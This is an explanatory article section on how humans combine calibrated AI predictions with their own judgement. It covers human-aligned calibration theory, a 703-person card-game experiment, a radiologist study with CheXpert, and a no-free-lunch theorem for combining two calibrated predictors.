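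If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to treat everyone in the cells with 8 diseased patients, which gets 48 of the 60 decisions right. But when the model shows 50%, a doctor following this rule would treat the patients about whom she has medium confidence and not those about whom she has high confidence, which a rational doctor won't do. The best she can do is treat the patients in both cells, which gets 42 decisions right. That is still better than the 36 she or the model would get right alone.

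A reversal like this could happen if the doctor's high confidence often came from an obvious shadow that the model had correctly classified as harmless. She would then be most confident in some of the cases where she was wrong. A better classifier wouldn't necessarily help, because Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can occur even if the model gives the true probability of disease given everything visible in the image. The doctor's confidence also depends on information outside the image.

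The theorem has been presented as a possible explanation for experiments in which uncalibrated confidence helped people, such as the one by Vodrahalli and colleagues. A simpler explanation for that experiment's result is that people neglected advice that was much better than their own judgement.

### Calibrating within levels of human confidence

The condition that repairs the problem is called alignment. It rules out reversals:

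P(disease | h, b) ≤ P(disease | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Here h and h′ are levels of the human's confidence, and b and b′ are probabilities from the model. If both confidences are at least as high for one group of patients as for another, disease must be at least as common in the first group. Under perfect alignment, some rational rule is also the best possible rule. If a few small reversals remain, the loss is limited. When a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and reversals are at most α, the best rational rule scores no more than 2.5α below the best possible rule. The exact definition also allows exceptions for a share α/2 of the cases at each level of human confidence. The theorem guarantees that a good rule exists, but it doesn't guarantee that users will find it.

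Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define human-aligned calibration as alignment plus ordinary calibration. The pneumonia example meets that definition, although the model's 70% is wrong for both groups. A stricter version requires the model to be calibrated at every level of the human's confidence. This is multicalibration with subsets defined by the human's confidence, and it guarantees alignment. Nalisnick and colleagues regard it as the right target for a model that advises someone with extra information.

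In the pneumonia example, a multicalibrated model would show 90% when the doctor's suspicion was strong and 50% when it was mild. In the grid, it would show 80% or 20%, and a doctor who followed those numbers would get 48 decisions right. But the doctor has to enter her confidence before the software can display a number. That number already includes her suspicion, so if she raised it because she felt sure, she would count her suspicion twice.

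The simplest method is to apply histogram binning separately to the labelled cases at each level of human confidence, with the same number of cases in every bin. The number of cases needed grows with the number of confidence levels and bins, and roughly quadruples when the tolerated error is halved. If one level of confidence is rare, the total must be large enough to include sufficient cases at that level.

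Three levels of human confidence and five bins of AI confidence make 15 cells. Estimating the frequency in each cell to within 10 percentage points would take about 1,000 images, even if every cell held the same number of images and the frequencies were near 77%. A set of 100 images is far too small, no matter how many people judge it.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also looked for reversals in existing data, using 15,063 judgements by 471 people on the same four tasks as the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues. Participants raised their estimates more when the AI's probability was higher, as rational users should. Alignment was best for city photographs, the only task where people with advice outperformed the AI alone. The other tasks fit the theory less well. Alignment was worst for the income task, yet people with advice almost matched the AI there, with an AUROC of 79.9% against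 80.0% for separating the two outcomes. On paintings, where alignment was second best, they reached only 82.0% against the AI's 86.7%. Because the four tasks differ in many ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of alignment.

### A card game with 703 participants

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) varied alignment directly in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. They recruited 703 people for an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile, stated their confidence that the drawn card was red, and guessed its colour. They then saw the AI's probability of red and could change their guess. Each correct final guess earned a point worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

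The AI was calibrated by design. For every probability it displayed, one pile had somewhat more red cards than that probability implied and another had fewer by the same amount, so the probability was right on average. The researchers controlled alignment by biasing which 21 cards participants saw.

In the least aligned group, the bias pulled participants' impressions towards the AI's number and often past it. When a pile had more red than the AI's number implied, the game favoured black cards by four to one, so participants felt less sure of red just when red was more likely. A second group saw cards biased the other way, and a third saw an unbiased sample. The fourth group saw cards biased the same way as the least aligned group's, but the AI's probabilities were recalibrated within four levels of human confidence. Each group had about 100 people, and the other 302 participants supplied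 data for the recalibration.

| Cards shown | Largest reversal | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's number | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's number | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards it, with recalibrated AI | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The largest reversal is the biggest drop in the chance of red from one situation to another where both confidences are the same or higher. The least aligned AI had a lower ECE than the two better aligned AIs that had not been recalibrated, so ECE would not have helped detect the problem.

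Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured how often people's final guess was the more common colour in the pile. When their first guess was the less common colour, people in the two better aligned groups switched to the more common one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group.

Alignment was probably not the only reason. Biasing the cards also changed which rounds people got wrong at first and how often the AI disagreed with them. The AI disagreed less often with people in the least aligned group, so it had fewer chances to correct a wrong guess. The theorem also accounts for little of the gap. The researchers calculated the best score a rational player could have achieved, and it barely differed between groups, while people's actual scores differed more.

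The comparison between the least aligned group and the recalibrated one is cleaner, because only the AI's numbers changed. Recalibration raised the share of right final guesses by about 2 percentage points both when the first guess was right, where the evidence was strong, and when it was wrong, where the evidence was weak. To get this small gain, the researchers used about 6,200 rounds of calibration data, after excluding 42 inattentive participants. They also used the true share of red cards in each pile, which is more precise than the colour of one drawn card. They expect a larger effect from more data or finer bins.

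The game is useful because researchers know exactly how likely red was in every round, which guess was best, and how misleading the visible cards were. With a photograph, they usually know only the correct label, so they must estimate the odds from many similar images. The human's evidence is also harder to describe, because a radiologist's confidence depends on training, the image and the patient's history, whereas a player's depended mainly on the share of red among 21 cards.

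The game shows that calibrated advice can work less well depending on how it relates to the user's own evidence. It can't show how often this happens with images or how much it reduces accuracy, because the researchers created the reversals by biasing the cards. The theory also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, so it applies more directly to "is this a tumour?" than to a choice among a thousand labels.

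### Radiologists with AI predictions and clinical histories

Radiologists often know things that an image classifier doesn't. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists combine that knowledge with AI predictions. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read X-rays from a collection of 324 past patients. They always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

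The AI was CheXpert, a network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays without clinical histories. Five experienced chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history, set the standard for judging accuracy. A condition counted as present if they gave it an average probability above 50%.

Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient once. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI's predictions and then again with them. These designs let the researchers compare the same person's judgements with and without AI, and check that memory or practice did not explain the results.

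The AI separated patients with and without a condition better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUROC of 0.85. Statistically combining its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates raised the AUROC to 0.88. Radiologists paid attention to the AI, since seeing its probabilities reduced the average gap between those probabilities and their own estimates by 18.3%. But on average their estimates came no closer to the specialists' standard, whereas seeing the clinical history brought them 4.0% closer.

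The average effect combines gains and losses that cancel out. Predictions helped when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent. Someone who combined all the evidence correctly could ignore unhelpful predictions, so seeing them would not reduce that person's average accuracy.

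### Why more information made some diagnoses worse

To explain the harm, the researchers compared radiologists with an ideal user who follows Bayes' rule. Their model is

final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own log-odds)

An ideal user has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to the evidence she already has. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) estimate b at 0.26 and d at 0.87 in the November 2025 revision of their paper, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. In the best-fitting model, they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

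Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself. If a radiologist gives the AI's evidence a quarter of the weight it deserves and it still changes her decision, full weight would have changed it too. She therefore changes her decision only when an ideal user would, so she misses some good corrections but makes no new mistakes.

Treating the evidence as independent is more dangerous. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 10%, and the AI shows 40%. If she took the AI's number at face value, she would multiply her odds by 2.7. With b at 0.26, she multiplies them by only 1.3 and moves to about 12.5%. But the AI may be reacting to a faint shadow that she has already examined and dismissed. In that case its 40% adds nothing, and she should stay at 10%. If the AI would usually show a higher number for such a shadow, its 40% is evidence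 against the condition, and she should go below 10%.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by how the AI's evidence at face value compared with what it really added.

| AI's evidence at face value | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the specialists' standard |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it should be | 24.7% | 0.111 closer |
| Right direction, but too strong | 53.8% | 0.033 further away |
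| Wrong direction | 21.5% | 0.043 further away |

The three effects, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero, which matches the average result. The fitted model predicts effects in the same directions but much smaller, so it probably leaves out part of what radiologists do. The 2026 version re-estimates the model with a different statistical method and again finds both errors.

The experiment did not vary the AI's calibration, so it can't show how much calibration contributed. But ordinary calibration wouldn't remove the double counting, because a prediction of 40% can be correct across all patients with similar X-rays and still be wrong for those the radiologist has put at 10%. A prediction calibrated separately for each level of her own estimate would be right for her patients, but she would have to give it full weight to benefit, and the radiologists in this experiment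 gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight they should have.

### Assistance or automation

If the AI helps radiologists only in some cases, a hospital could show them its predictions in just those cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign each possible case of airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They set the cost of a radiologist at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

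When a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the best policy gave almost every case to the AI. When the cost was high enough, the policy gave about half of the cases to radiologists, mostly without showing them the AI's prediction. Showing radiologists the prediction was rarely the best choice. It improved their judgement most reliably in cases where the AI alone did even better, and it didn't save time. If radiologists were ideal users of the predictions, the best policy would have them handle many more cases with the AI's prediction in view.

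The researchers conclude that radiologists and AI should mostly handle separate cases instead of working on the same ones together. This agrees with the experiment on true and false statements in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by two of the same researchers, where showing people the AI's uncertain predictions had almost no benefit. But nobody tested the X-ray policy on new cases, and hidden information and radiologists' reactions to a harder mix of cases could each limit its gains.

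The specialists' standard is also an expert opinion, not a confirmed diagnosis, but the main results held when the researchers used other standards, including one restricted to clear cases. A larger uncertainty is whether radiologists could learn to combine the evidence better. They saw 50 example patients with the AI's output before they began, but the study did not test longer training. CheXpert also dates from 2019, and with a more accurate model it would probably be best to automate more cases.

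### No free lunch from two calibrated predictors

Even without human biases, a team can't tell from calibration alone whom to believe. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider two or more perfectly calibrated predictors and a fixed rule that turns their probabilities into a yes or no. They prove that the rule must essentially always follow the same predictor even just to guarantee that it is never less accurate than the worst one.

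Here is an example with 32 patients, built by the method in their proof. The rule is to follow whichever of the two is more confident, meaning further from 50%.

| Patients | Diseased? | Doctor's estimate | Model's estimate | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 75% | 20% | No |
| 1 | No | 75% | 0% | No |
| 12 | No | 0% | 20% | No |
| 3 | Yes | 20% | 75% | No |
| 1 | No | 0% | 75% | No |
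| 12 | No | 20% | 0% | No |

The doctor and the model are both perfectly calibrated. The doctor gives four patients a 75% chance of having the disease, and three of them have it. She gives 15 patients a 20% chance, and again three have it. The same is true of the model. Either one alone gets 28 of the 32 patients right. The rule gets 26 right and misses every diseased patient. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same answers as the rule.

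The rule fails because a patient given a calibrated estimate of 20% may have a different chance of disease once the other estimate is known. Here, every patient who gets 20% from one member and 75% from the other has the disease. A team that had learned this from past cases could classify all 32 patients correctly. In another hospital, the same pair of estimates might mean the patient is healthy, and a team couldn't tell the two hospitals apart from the two calibration records alone.

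The theorem allows one exception. A calibrated estimate of exactly 0% or 100% is always right, so the team can safely follow one member except when the other is certain. In the example, following the doctor unless the model shows 0% gets 29 patients right. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one member the main responsibility and letting the other overrule only obvious errors. The guarantee doesn't extend to an estimate of 95%, and softmax never gives exactly 0 or 1 except through rounding.

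By the theorem, every other rule fails in at least one situation, though not necessarily often. Kerrigan and colleagues' combinations of human and model predictions outperformed both partners on real photographs, but they used labelled examples and assumed that the partners' errors were independent within each category. The theorem does not assume any such knowledge of how the partners' predictions relate to each other and to the truth.

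The proof also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and fixed rules, and it counts only right and wrong answers. It doesn't hold for squared error, the basis of the Brier score, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. In the example, averaging the probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.068, better than the 0.098 that the doctor and the model each get, even though the yes-or-no answers based on the averages are worse.
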